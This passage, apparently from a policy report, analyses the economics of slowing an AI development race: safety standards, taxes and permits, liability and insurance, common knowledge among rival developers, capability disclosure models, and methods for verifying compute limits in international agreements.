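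Suppose the law instead requires a level of 0.5 from the general-purpose developer and 1 from the finished product. Each company then adds 0.5 and earns 0.5 × 1 − 0.5² = 0.25 from safety, more than the 0.1875 it earned without regulation. Both companies prefer this outcome, but without the law neither could trust the other to make the extra investment. The law acts as a commitment device, like the binding contracts discussed earlier.

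In the model, these gains arise because customers pay for safety. If they paid nothing for it, the companies would invest nothing in it without regulation, so a low standard could not make the product less safe, and a high one would only add costs for both. A low standard also backfires only if a developer can pass the safety work on to another company. Two rival developers that each sell a finished product have no specialist to rely on, so the model gives no reason to expect a low standard to backfire between them. A law that regulates only the companies that deploy AI systems is more likely to backfire, especially if it demands no more safety than they already provide.

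## Prices on harm: taxes, permits, liability and insurance

A fine deters a developer from breaking a rule only if it exceeds what the developer gains by breaking it. A price on racing is instead set equal to the harm that racing does to others. A developer may still race if it pays that price, so it races only if its own gain is larger than the harm.

### Taxing the harm, or bargaining over it

The economist Arthur Pigou set out this idea in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), where the tax on an activity equals the harm it does to others. In the two-developer example, the tax is 5. A developer that races alone then gets 8 − 5 = 3, which is less than the 6 it would get from pacing. Any tax above 2 would be enough to stop it.

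The choice between a tax of 3 and a tax of 5 matters when the authority doesn't know what a developer stands to gain. If one developer gained 4 from racing instead of 2, a tax of 3 would not stop it, although the pair would lose 1 overall. If it gained 7, the pair would be better off by 2, and a tax of 5 would let it race, while a ban would not. An authority that charges the full harm needs to know only the harm, including the harm to outsiders. If racing also does 20 of harm to the public, the right tax is 25, and even the developer with 7 to gain should pace.

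Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that the parties can sometimes solve the problem by bargaining. If the law lets each developer veto the other's racing, a developer would pay at most 2 for permission to race, but its rival would want at least 5, so the developer paces. If the law instead lets everyone race, the rival would pay up to 5 for restraint and the developer would accept anything above 2, so the developer still paces, and the only difference is that the rival pays it to do so.

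For this to work, someone has to define and enforce the right, bargaining has to cost less than the gain of 3 that the parties can share, and everyone harmed has to take part. Private information can also prevent a deal, as in Myerson's example of a sale. When racing endangers millions of people, each of them would rather let others pay for the developers' restraint, so Coase's bargain becomes a collective action problem again.

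With tradable permits, the government fixes the total amount of a harmful activity and hands out permits for it. Firms bargain only over who uses the permits, by buying and selling them. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, note that the initial allocation of permits does not affect which firms end up using them, unless trading is unusually costly. A government can therefore give permits away to win political support without weakening the limit.

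### A price or a limit

If an authority knew how much each developer gained from speed, it could get the same result by taxing speed or capping it. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman asked which works better when the authority doesn't know this.

Suppose a developer moves x units faster than the safe pace. Its marginal gain from speed is either 9 − x or 11 − x, with equal probability, and only the developer knows which. If each extra unit of speed does 5 units of harm, the ideal x is 4 in the first case and 6 in the second. A tax of 5 per unit leads the developer to choose the ideal x in either case, while a cap of 5 makes it 1 unit too fast in the first case and 1 unit too slow in the second.

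Now suppose that speed is harmless up to 3.75, and that beyond that each further unit adds 4 more harm than the one before. At a speed of 5, another unit of speed again adds 5 to the harm. But the ideal speeds are now 4.8 and 5.2, so the cap is nearly right, while the tax still leads to speeds of 4 or 6.

| Harm from extra speed | Average loss with a tax of 5 | Average loss with a cap of 5 |
|---|---|---|
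| Constant | 0 | 0.5 |
| Rises steeply past a threshold | 1.6 | 0.1 |

Weitzman's rule is that a price works better than a cap if the developer's gain from extra speed changes faster than the harm does, and worse if the harm changes faster. If AI becomes much more dangerous once capabilities pass a safety threshold, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rule favours a cap just below that threshold. The case for a cap is weaker if nobody knows where the threshold is, because the expected harm then rises more gradually.

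The rule often favours a tax on carbon dioxide. Climate damage depends on emissions accumulated over many decades, so one year's emissions barely change the harm done by the next ton. A year of racing could move AI a much larger share of the way to a dangerous level of capability, so the argument for a carbon tax doesn't directly apply to AI.

### Carbon, sulphur and fish

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) combined 80 evaluations of 21 carbon taxes and permit schemes. On average, introducing a carbon price reduced emissions by 10.4% compared with having no carbon price. Journals tend to publish significant results more readily than null ones, and correcting for this lowers the estimate to 6.8% (95% confidence interval 5.6% to 8.1%).

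The evidence is better on whether a carbon price works than on how high it should be. Emissions did not fall more under schemes with higher prices.

| Scheme | Average price per ton | Reduction, before the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants in the north-eastern United States | $3 | 21% |
| Chinese pilot schemes | below $8 | 13.1% |
| British Columbia | $18 | 5.4% |
| European Union | $20 | 7.3% |

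The American scheme began at about the same time as the shale boom made natural gas much cheaper, and reducing emissions probably cost less in China, so these results don't show that low prices work better. Almost all of the variation in prices is between schemes, which makes the data weak evidence of what happens when one country raises its price. Studies of fuel prices are better evidence of this, and in them a 1% price rise reduces consumption by 0.31% to 0.85% in the long run. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues also judged 46% of the evaluations to have a medium or high risk of bias, although leaving these out hardly changed the average.

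A low carbon price can reduce emissions because some are cheap to avoid. In the two-developer example, racing is all or nothing, so a tax of 1.9 would not change what either developer does. Real developers can slow down by degrees, but if they all value speed far more than the tax, it would mostly raise revenue.

Power plants in the United States began trading permits to emit sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, in 1995. By 2000 the scheme covered about 3,200 generating units and capped their emissions at roughly half the 1980 level. Schmalensee and Stavins report that power plants emitted 36% less in 2004 than in 1990, even though coal-fired plants generated 25% more electricity. Estimates of the cost savings compared with conventional regulation range from 15% to 90%. Almost every plant complied, because each had to measure its emissions continuously and pay a fine of $2,000 for every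 ton not covered by a permit.

Trading caused only part of the reduction. The government had deregulated the railways years earlier, which made it much cheaper to bring low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to power plants further east. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early reductions to this.

A single permit price also doesn't reflect where the harm falls. Chan, Chupp and colleagues estimate in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits* that in 2002 the scheme cost $200 million less than a uniform standard with the same total emissions, and did $170 million less damage to health. But they also estimate that it did $2.1 billion more damage than if plants had not traded permits, because plants in the western United States sold permits to eastern plants with more people living nearby. Permits for computing power would have the same weakness if a careless developer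 could buy them from a careful one.

Governments have applied the idea to fishing too. With catch shares, an authority sets the total catch and gives each fisher a fixed, often tradable, share of it. This gives each fisher a reason to protect the stock, unlike the herders on Hardin's open pasture. In *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008) compared fisheries with and without catch shares, using records from more than 11,000 fisheries between 1950 and 2003. Those with catch shares were half as likely to have collapsed by 2003, according to Pacific Standard's *Teach a Man to Share a Fish, and He’ll Fish Forever*.

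It is less clear how much of this difference the shares caused. Governments chose which fisheries would get them, and may have chosen those that were easier to manage. Catch shares also usually come with a firm limit on the total catch and closer monitoring, either of which could protect a fish stock without any trading.

### When a price replaces a duty

A price can also make people feel entitled to do what they previously avoided. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, describes an experiment at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3 at the time, for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals almost doubled, and they stayed at the higher rate after the centres dropped the fine twelve weeks later.

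One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about making a teacher wait, and the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. Another is that parents learned from the fine how little would happen if they were late. A much larger fine would probably have worked, so the experiment shows the danger of setting a price too low. In China's Guangdong province, by contrast, even a low carbon price seems to have reduced emissions, partly by signalling that the government was serious.

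Either could happen with AI. If a developer's staff and investors regard racing as irresponsible, a small tax might lead them to see it as merely expensive, or it might lead them to expect heavier regulation. If the first effect is stronger, repealing the tax would not be enough to undo the damage.

### Pricing computing power

A government can measure how much computing power (compute) a developer buys, but it can't easily measure how fast the developer is progressing. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines whether making compute more expensive would make AI safer.

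In their model, each developer divides its compute between performance and safety. A developer that spends Y on performance and X on safety achieves

p = B·Y^β and s = A·X^α / p^θ,

where p is its performance and s is the odds that its system causes no disaster. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of the total performance. The exponents α and β measure how well extra compute improves safety and performance. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it becomes more capable. Jensen and colleagues link a high θ to a large "safety tax", by which they mean the extra cost of building a safe system, not a levy.

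For identical developers, they find that more expensive compute improves safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is θ = 1, and a system has a 90% chance of being safe. If a compute tax makes its developer halve the compute used for each purpose, that chance rises to about 93% when θ is 2 but falls to about 88% when θ is 0.5. In the second case, doing less safety research reduces safety by more than building a less capable system improves it. There is little evidence on the value of θ.

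The tax has this weakness because it also raises the cost of safety research. Taxing only the compute used for performance would avoid the problem, but the government would have to distinguish it from compute used for safety. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts that give a developer cheaper compute in return for committing to a certain level of safety.

Jensen and colleagues also consider subsidising a single developer. A large enough subsidy makes disaster as unlikely as one wants, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can devote its cheap compute to safety. This assumes that the prize for winning is fixed; if better performance were valuable in itself, the winner would still want to spend on it. Smaller subsidies often backfire, even when they go to a developer that is somewhat more worried about disaster than its rival. The rival then spends less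 on safety to keep up, and the careful developer may not be able to make up for it. These results come from solving the model for many sets of numbers, so they are regularities, not proofs.

Governments could also subsidise safety work. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) proposes tax credits for safety research, modelled on a 1983 American law that encouraged companies to develop drugs for rare diseases. Arbel intends the credits to redirect money that companies already have. OpenAI, for example, promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then but, by Arbel's account, gave it only 1% to 2%.

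The main difficulty is again telling safety research from capability research, since a company could claim the credit for work it would have done anyway. Arbel replies that companies already invest so much in capabilities that diverting a modest subsidy to them would make no sense, but a company wouldn't need to divert anything to claim the credit this way. A research credit also doesn't change the gain from racing. Unless safety research slows a developer down or the credit depends on pacing, a developer can collect it and still race for a payoff of 8 instead of 6.

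### Liability and the limits of a firm's assets

Liability makes developers pay for harm after it happens. Suppose racing costs others 5 because it creates a 5% chance of an accident that costs them 100. Under strict liability, a developer pays for every accident it causes, so racing adds 0.05 × 100 = 5 to its expected costs. This is the same amount as Pigou's tax, but the government doesn't have to estimate the 5%. A negligence rule is weaker here because a developer pays only if it took too little care. A developer that ran the customary tests might owe nothing, even if the danger came from its speed.

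Strict liability can fail to deter a developer when the harm exceeds its assets. With assets of 30, the developer loses at most 30 in an accident, so racing adds only 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 to its expected costs. It gains 2 from racing, so it races. It would need assets of at least 40 for liability to deter it. The legal scholar Steven Shavell named this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. The larger the possible catastrophe, the smaller the share of the harm the developer can be made to pay for, and after a severe enough catastrophe there may be no courts to award damages.

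The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. In the example, liability leaves 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 of the expected harm unpaid. If racing also carries a 25% chance of a minor accident, adding 3.5 / 0.25 = 14 to the damages for that accident covers the remaining 3.5 in expectation, and the developer can afford 14. But a court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen, and the approach fails if no minor accident comes before the catastrophe.

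Legislators have concentrated on more ordinary harm. A revised European Union law treats software as a product, so a person injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation without proving negligence. The law applies to products sold from December 2026. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

### Insurance

A government could also require developers to insure themselves. If the policy paid up to 100, victims would no longer depend on the developer's own assets. An insurer that can tell who is racing would charge a racing developer about 5 more than a pacing one, so the developer would face the full price before any accident. If the insurer can't tell them apart, both would pay the same premium, so racing would cost nothing extra. Compulsory insurance deters racing only if insurers inspect their customers and the cover is large. A policy that pays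 no more than 30 would leave the racing developer with an extra cost of 1.5, as before.

Insurers also have limited assets. American law requires each nuclear power plant to carry $500 million of private insurance and makes all reactor operators share any further damages, up to a total of about $16 billion. Each operator therefore helps pay for a large accident at another's plant, which gives it a financial reason to care how the others behave. The industry is not liable for damages above the total.

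Many insurers have so far tried to limit their exposure to AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that the insurers AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Insurers worry more about thousands of simultaneous losses from a fault in a widely used model than about a large loss at one customer, which they can usually survive.

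Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has covered the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's of London began backing policies from the start-up Armilla that pay out when an AI tool performs badly. These policies put a price on commercial failures, not on catastrophe. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy thought the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for very little of a disaster on the scale assumed in models of AI races.

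### A fee on joint work between laboratories

Working together can also do harm that the partners don't pay for. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) describes two laboratories that can share computing power, data and discoveries. Sharing makes both more valuable, but both also deploy advanced AI sooner, which leaves less time for safety research. A "matchmaker" arranges these deals, charges a fee for the added danger and spends the money on safety research.

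The chance of a safe deployment after τ years of safety research is 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed of that research. Suppose λ is 0.2 and τ is 5, so the chance is 63%. If a laboratory's value grows by 20% a year, a deal that raises it by 5% brings deployment forward by about three months. Kapelko adds the effects on the two laboratories and bases the fee on the total, half a year. Each lost year lowers the chance of safety by 7.4 percentage points at the margin. If a disaster would cost 100, the fee is therefore 0.074 × 0.5 × 100, or about 3.7.

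The laboratories will pay this fee if the deal is worth more than 3.7 to them and arranging it themselves would cost more than 3.7. If the deal is worth 5 and they could arrange it themselves for 4, they use the matchmaker. But if a disaster would cost 200, the fee rises to 7.4, and they would rather deal directly. Because the mechanism is voluntary, the laboratories have most reason to avoid it when their joint work is most dangerous. Kapelko answers that the matchmaker would exclude any laboratory it caught dealing directly, and that the laboratory would lose more from missing future deals than it saved on the fee. This threat works only if those future deals are still worth having at the higher fee.

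Kapelko's larger aim is to eliminate the "Suicide Region" in an earlier model by Tan (2025). This is the range of circumstances in which competition makes a laboratory deploy AI even though the expected result, counting the risk, is a loss. Suppose that development costs 10, the laboratory that comes second gets 20% of the prize, and a disaster causes a loss of 100. The region then disappears once the chance of safe deployment reaches about 97%. Reaching that level in the same five years would require safety research to go 3.4 times as fast as in the example.

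Kapelko proves that the fund can achieve this in finite time if little of the research it pays for also speeds up capabilities. But when nearly all of the progress comes from the fund, doubling the number of deals shortens the wait by less than a third. If too much of the research speeds up capabilities, further deals make matters worse. In the stricter version of the model, expanding the fund without limit eventually backfires if any of the research speeds up capabilities.

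The fee's more basic limitation is that it applies only to deals between laboratories, so a developer that races on its own pays nothing. In the two-developer example, the temptation gain of 2 would remain.

### Collecting a price across borders

If only one country taxes racing, its developer paces and gets 1 while a foreign rival races and gets 8. Without the tax, both would race and get 3. Each government would like the other to impose the tax, so the governments now face the dilemma that their developers faced. The European Union's carbon market shows that states can share a price, but it covers countries that already have common laws and courts.

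A government could collect the tax from suppliers instead. Jensen and colleagues point out that a producer with market power over an important input can influence developers' decisions about safety. Because only a few companies make advanced AI chips, a levy on chips would reach foreign developers that buy them, until those developers found or built another source. Arbel suggests giving American buyers a tax credit, for example 10%, for using AI services with a safety certificate, so that foreign developers would have a reason to qualify. The credit would not influence a military programme that sells nothing. Kapelko concedes that government programmes could bypass the matchmaker too. Governments could also impose tariffs on countries that refuse to tax racing.

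### Pricing a harm that nobody can measure

Pigou's tax requires an estimate of the harm, and Kapelko acknowledges that there is no accepted measure of it for AI. The estimate matters less at the point in the matchmaker model when safety research has become just fast enough to close the Suicide Region, because Kapelko's formula for the fee then no longer contains the harm from a disaster. That harm still has a weak effect on how fast the research has to be, so in the example, doubling the harm from 100 to 200 raises the fee at that point by about 20%. Earlier in the race, when the fee matters most, doubling the harm doubles the fee.

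A government can also set a limit first and let trading determine the price. When Congress capped sulphur dioxide emissions, it had no credible estimates of the benefits, and it set the cap just before the point where further cuts seemed likely to become much more expensive. Later studies estimated the benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year and the costs at no more than $2 billion. More than 95% of the benefits came from people breathing cleaner air, although Congress had acted mainly to protect forests and lakes. A government might similarly limit AI development at the point where further delay would become very costly, but a cap chosen this way could be far too loose.

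Whoever sets such a limit needs the power to change it. The sulphur law did not let the environmental agency tighten the cap when evidence of the health effects emerged. The agency tried to tighten it through other rules, and states and companies sued. Permit prices rose above $1,200 a ton in 2005 because traders expected a tighter cap. They fell from $315 to $115 on the day in 2008 when a court struck down the new rules, and were below $1 by 2012.

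The authority doesn't need to measure the harm if it is clearly larger than anything a developer could gain. The tax only has to exceed the temptation gain, which is 2 in the two-developer example whether the harm is 5 or 500. The authority can estimate that gain at least roughly from investors' valuations and developers' own spending. A tax set this way works like a ban, so it gives up the main advantage of a price, which is that a developer can go ahead when its gain is larger than the harm.

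## What rivals know about each other

Fines and taxes depend on what an authority knows about the developers, but the developers' own choices also depend on what they know about each other and about the dangers of racing. Evidence that racing is dangerous can help two developers settle on mutual pacing. Learning how advanced a rival is can make a race more dangerous, while knowing what a rival is doing now makes cheating easier to punish.

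### Knowing that everyone knows

In the stag hunt from the opening section, a developer that races alone gets 5 instead of 8. Each developer wants to pace if it is more than two thirds sure that the other will. A developer that learns about the danger privately may still not be that sure, because its rival may not have heard about it.

Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class where each student knows that the instructor will be late but may think that nobody else does. When one student says so aloud, it becomes common knowledge, although nobody learns anything new about the instructor.

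*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989) showed that even a long exchange of messages can fail to create common knowledge. To apply the argument to the two developers, suppose the danger is equally likely to be mild or severe. If it is mild, the original payoffs apply and racing is dominant. If it is severe, the game is the stag hunt. Only developer A finds out which. If the danger is severe, A's computer sends B a message, B's computer automatically confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one is.

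If B receives nothing, the danger is almost certainly mild, so B races. If A sends its message but receives no confirmation, either the message or the confirmation got lost. It is slightly more likely that the message did, because B's computer sends a confirmation only if the message arrives. A therefore thinks B is slightly more likely than not to have heard nothing and to race, so A races too. If B received the message but no reply to its confirmation, it reasons about A in the same way. The argument repeats at every step, so both developers race even after 20 confirmations.

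This depends on pacing being the riskier choice. If the payoff from racing alone were 3 instead of 5, a developer could choose pacing if it were only 40% sure that its rival would pace too. A could then pace without waiting for a confirmation, and B could pace as soon as it received the first message.

Real people would probably stop worrying after a few confirmations, and Rubinstein himself found his result counterintuitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply by the philosopher Harvey Lederman, who shows that a few messages can be enough if one player thinks it likely enough that the other is not strictly rational. Coordination may also need only a weaker condition, in which each party is nearly certain of the danger, nearly certain that the other is nearly certain, and so on.

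With more than two developers, it matters who talks to whom. In an example adapted from Michael Chwe's work on revolts, four developers are each willing to pace if at least two others do, and each knows only the intentions of those it talks to. If they form a square, with each talking to its two neighbours, each knows of three willing developers, including itself, which would be enough. But a developer can't tell whether its neighbours also know of three, so all four race. If three of them all talk to one another, those three can pace. *Faulty Communication* extends Rubinstein's result to groups whose members meet publicly but never all together. A series of bilateral talks may therefore achieve less than one meeting of all the leading developers.

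Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues tested whether people act on this difference in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014). Participants played a butcher or a baker, who could work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to work with the other for a higher profit, which they earned only if both chose to work together. Some learned the payoffs through private messages, which in some versions also told them what their partner knew. Others heard the payoffs over a loudspeaker. More people tried to work together after the loudspeaker announcement than when they knew only that their partner had the information. The four experiments included 1,033 people in total, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

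People can also see common knowledge where there is none. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) described events that two characters had either witnessed together or learned about separately. When the characters had witnessed the event together, participants accepted 63% of the time that the characters' beliefs about each other's beliefs were justified to any depth. They still did so 23% of the time when one character had found out without the other's knowledge. The heads of AI companies could likewise overestimate how much their rivals know about a concern they all hold privately. A public statement, such as the open letter on pacing that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed in 2026, reduces uncertainty about what rivals know.

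None of this helps in the original prisoner's dilemma, where a developer gains 2 by racing even if it is certain its rival will pace. Common knowledge of those payoffs only makes each developer more certain that the other will race. Public evidence about the danger helps if it changes both what a developer expects to get from racing alone and what it expects its rival to do.

### Knowing how advanced a rival is

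*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the race model used in the analysis of the windfall clause. As before, each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level s is the chance of avoiding disaster, and the enmity e is how much worse it is for a team to lose to a safe AI than to build one itself. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. A team can add at most 1 to its score by dropping all precautions, so when μ is large, capability matters much more than dropping precautions.

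Suppose two teams are competing and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth es more to it than losing. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of s = μ/(2e), or at full safety if that figure is above 1.

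If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(1 + e), again up to full safety. A weak team takes large risks because it rarely wins, so it has little to lose from added danger, and cutting corners improves its chances. A disaster is therefore likely only if both teams are weak.

If both teams' capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, as in the windfall example, so the race is most dangerous when the teams are nearly equal. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster.

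| Enmity e | Importance of skill μ | Neither capability known | Each knows its own | Both public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, the danger is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Publishing both teams' capabilities, rather than letting each team know only its own, increases the danger when skill matters a great deal, because the two teams are then more likely to be nearly level than to both be weak. It reduces the danger when enmity is low and skill matters less. Adding teams usually increases the danger. With five teams instead of two, the figures in the third row rise to 20%, 33% and 45%.

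Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to the case of complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would succeed. AI developers now routinely compare their released models on public tests, so they know roughly where they stand. They could still keep their unreleased models secret, but that could not restore the complete ignorance that makes the first case so safe.

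In this model the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), a state with a lower score can win by luck. Each state's score is its capability minus its safety, and a state that leads by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.1, it wins 55% of the time if m is 2, 65% if m is 6 and 88% if m is 20.

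The higher the decisiveness (m), the more dangerous it is for two states to discover that they are level. In this model, each then chooses a safety level of 2/(me), where e is enmity, or full safety if that is above 1. At an enmity of 0.9, both choose full safety when m is 2, but only 37% when m is 6 and 11% when m is 20. If they discover instead that one is far ahead, the laggard has less reason to take risks and the leader can be more careful.

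Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that publishing capabilities is riskier than keeping them private only when small leads are highly decisive. In the case they plot, with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, publishing becomes the riskier choice at a decisiveness of m = 6. Even at high decisiveness, the choice may not matter much in this case, because Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, which apply when the better performer always wins, give a risk of about 49% either way. Publishing does more harm when μ is higher.

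Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the argument with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had built 40 intercontinental missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States might not have pursued such a risky strategy if the Soviet Union had backed up its claims. But after learning that it was ahead, the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so false beliefs about the gap cannot explain the whole build-up.

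Their example of harmful disclosure is Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose launch in October 1957 revealed that the United States was narrowly behind. The United States sped up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later. These cases show how the two effects could work, but not how often each occurs.

Neither model lets rivals respond to each other, which is important for pacing. Each team chooses its safety level once, so a team that learns its rival's capability can't use that knowledge to reward restraint or punish racing. The basic models also assume that only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. If both states' safety levels count equally, Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula for complete ignorance implies 45% less safety at an enmity of 0.9, unless the states were already choosing full safety with some margin.

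### Knowing what a rival is doing

When rivals can respond, the threat of renewed racing deters cheating better the sooner they notice it, so a delay before hidden models become visible weakens the threat. Cartels provide evidence from real markets because their members face a similar temptation. Each seller gains by secretly cutting its price while the others keep theirs high.

Danish producers of ready-mixed concrete used to give customers confidential discounts, so a producer could not be sure what its rivals charged. In October 1993 the competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms actually charged for two grades of concrete in three regions. It hoped to stimulate competition, but average prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year. In *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (1997), the economists Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Baltzer Overgaard found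 that neither an upturn in business nor a shortage of capacity explained much of the increase. They concluded that publication had probably weakened competition by letting firms see each other's prices. Evidence from a single industry with no comparison group cannot prove this, but the increase is hard to reconcile with the authority's expectation of more competition.

American sugar refiners formed a cartel called the Sugar Institute in the late 1920s. In *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (2001), David Genesove and Wallace Mullin used detailed notes from the refiners' weekly meetings to study how it worked. The cartel standardised the refiners' terms of business and had them announce their prices openly and give no secret discounts, so that price cuts were easier to spot, but it did not fix prices or output.

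The refiners also used their meetings to judge whether a suspicious deal was cheating and to explain unusual deals before rivals misread them. Some refiners did cheat, but the others retaliated only to a limited extent, rather than punishing them permanently as in grim trigger. AI developers would need a similar forum because a large purchase of computing power, for example, might mean that a developer is racing or just that it has more customers to serve.

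Progress in AI is harder to observe and compare than prices, so visibility may help a pacing agreement less than it helped these sellers. Visibility can also spread racing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. The threat of such a response can deter cheating, but a false report could also trigger the response.

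In both industries, customers paid higher prices because of the sellers' restraint. In 1936 the US Supreme Court ruled against the sugar refiners' agreement to stick to their announced prices, but did not object to the announcements themselves. If developers exchanged prices or sales plans under a pacing agreement, that could help them overcharge customers without making anyone safer.

### What a pacing agreement should share

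The developers should share evidence of danger in a way that lets each see that the others have received it. Presenting test results at a meeting of all the leading developers would help them coordinate more than sending each a confidential copy. The results can show that a model is dangerous without explaining how to misuse it.

Rivals should also quickly share evidence of their conduct. An inspector could report whether each developer had kept to the agreed pace since the last check, without publishing the developers' methods or test scores. How the inspector could verify this is a separate problem.

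Exact capabilities should stay confidential if the leaders may be close and a small lead could decide the race. Disclosing them only when the gap is large would not work, because developers would then infer from silence that they were close. But with capabilities confidential, a developer that overestimates its rival may race for no reason. The inspector could reassure it by certifying that nobody has passed an agreed level of capability, which would not reveal who is ahead.

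Conduct and capability are hard to separate completely. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, capability is the total of past speeds, so developers that know where their rivals started and how fast they have moved can calculate the gap. A report that a developer has stayed within the limit reveals less than a report of its actual speed. In the pacing equilibrium, though, the leader waits for the laggard to catch up, so someone has to tell the developers when they are level. If the agreement then collapsed, they would be level and know it, which is the most dangerous position in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

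Some technical knowledge can serve as a side payment. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side keeps to the pact out of self-interest. When the rewards for being ahead are high, however, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. The rivals would therefore need at least a rough idea of each other's capabilities to tell whether the pact would work.

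## Verifying restraint in AI development

Verification means checking a promise against evidence that the party who made it can't easily fake. An inspector needs such evidence to certify that a developer has kept to an agreed pace. Rival states need verification even more than rival companies do, because no court above them can order a search.

A pacing agreement could limit how many advanced chips each party owns, how large its training runs are and how capable its unreleased models may become. It could also require a minimum of safety work. Chips are the easiest of these to check because they are physical objects made by only a few companies. Frontier AI also requires them, so the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) treats computing power as one of the most promising things to verify.

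The same chips can serve customers, do safety research or train a forbidden model, so the verifier has to find out what they compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each party declares what its data centres have done. The verifier then checks that the declaration is true and that the resulting models have the properties the agreement requires. It must also check that those data centres did nothing else and that nobody runs a hidden one. The analysis covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months.

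Unreleased models are also hard to check, because a developer could give evaluators a weaker model than the one its own staff use. The verifier therefore has to match the model it tests to the record of the training run that produced it. Safety work is even harder to check, because a developer could present capability research as safety research. Tax credits for safety work have the same problem.

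### Methods and their gaps

The table relies mainly on Baker and colleagues, who reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts.

| Method | Readiness | Main cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip declarations and sales records | Usable now | Audits of makers and buyers | Chips missing from the records |
| Data-centre inspection | Usable now | Foreign inspectors at sensitive sites | Shows where chips are, not what they compute |
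| Power meters and other sensors | Needs research, but could fit existing chips | Sensors and a separate, trusted computing cluster | Disguised code might pass the check |
| Network taps | Needs research; some versions could fit existing chips | Devices that both sides have vetted | No proven way to tell from the traffic that chips ran only the declared job |
| Security features inside chips | Basic versions are common; trustworthy ones need research | Replacing insecure chips | A supplier could build in a secret flaw |
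| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Nearly ready | Protecting and rewarding staff | Fails if the few who know are loyal |
| National intelligence | In use now | More hostility between the parties | Findings are hard to prove to third parties |

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. They say inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none are removed. Later, chips might report their own location.

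Power meters are more useful when combined with spot checks. The developer records what each job did, and the verifier picks a few segments at random, runs them again on trusted chips and compares the results. The meters show roughly how much computing the data centre did in total. If the segments match and the declared jobs account for the total, little computing was left for undeclared jobs. But if the verifier can estimate the total only to within 10%, up to a tenth of the data centre's work could go undetected.

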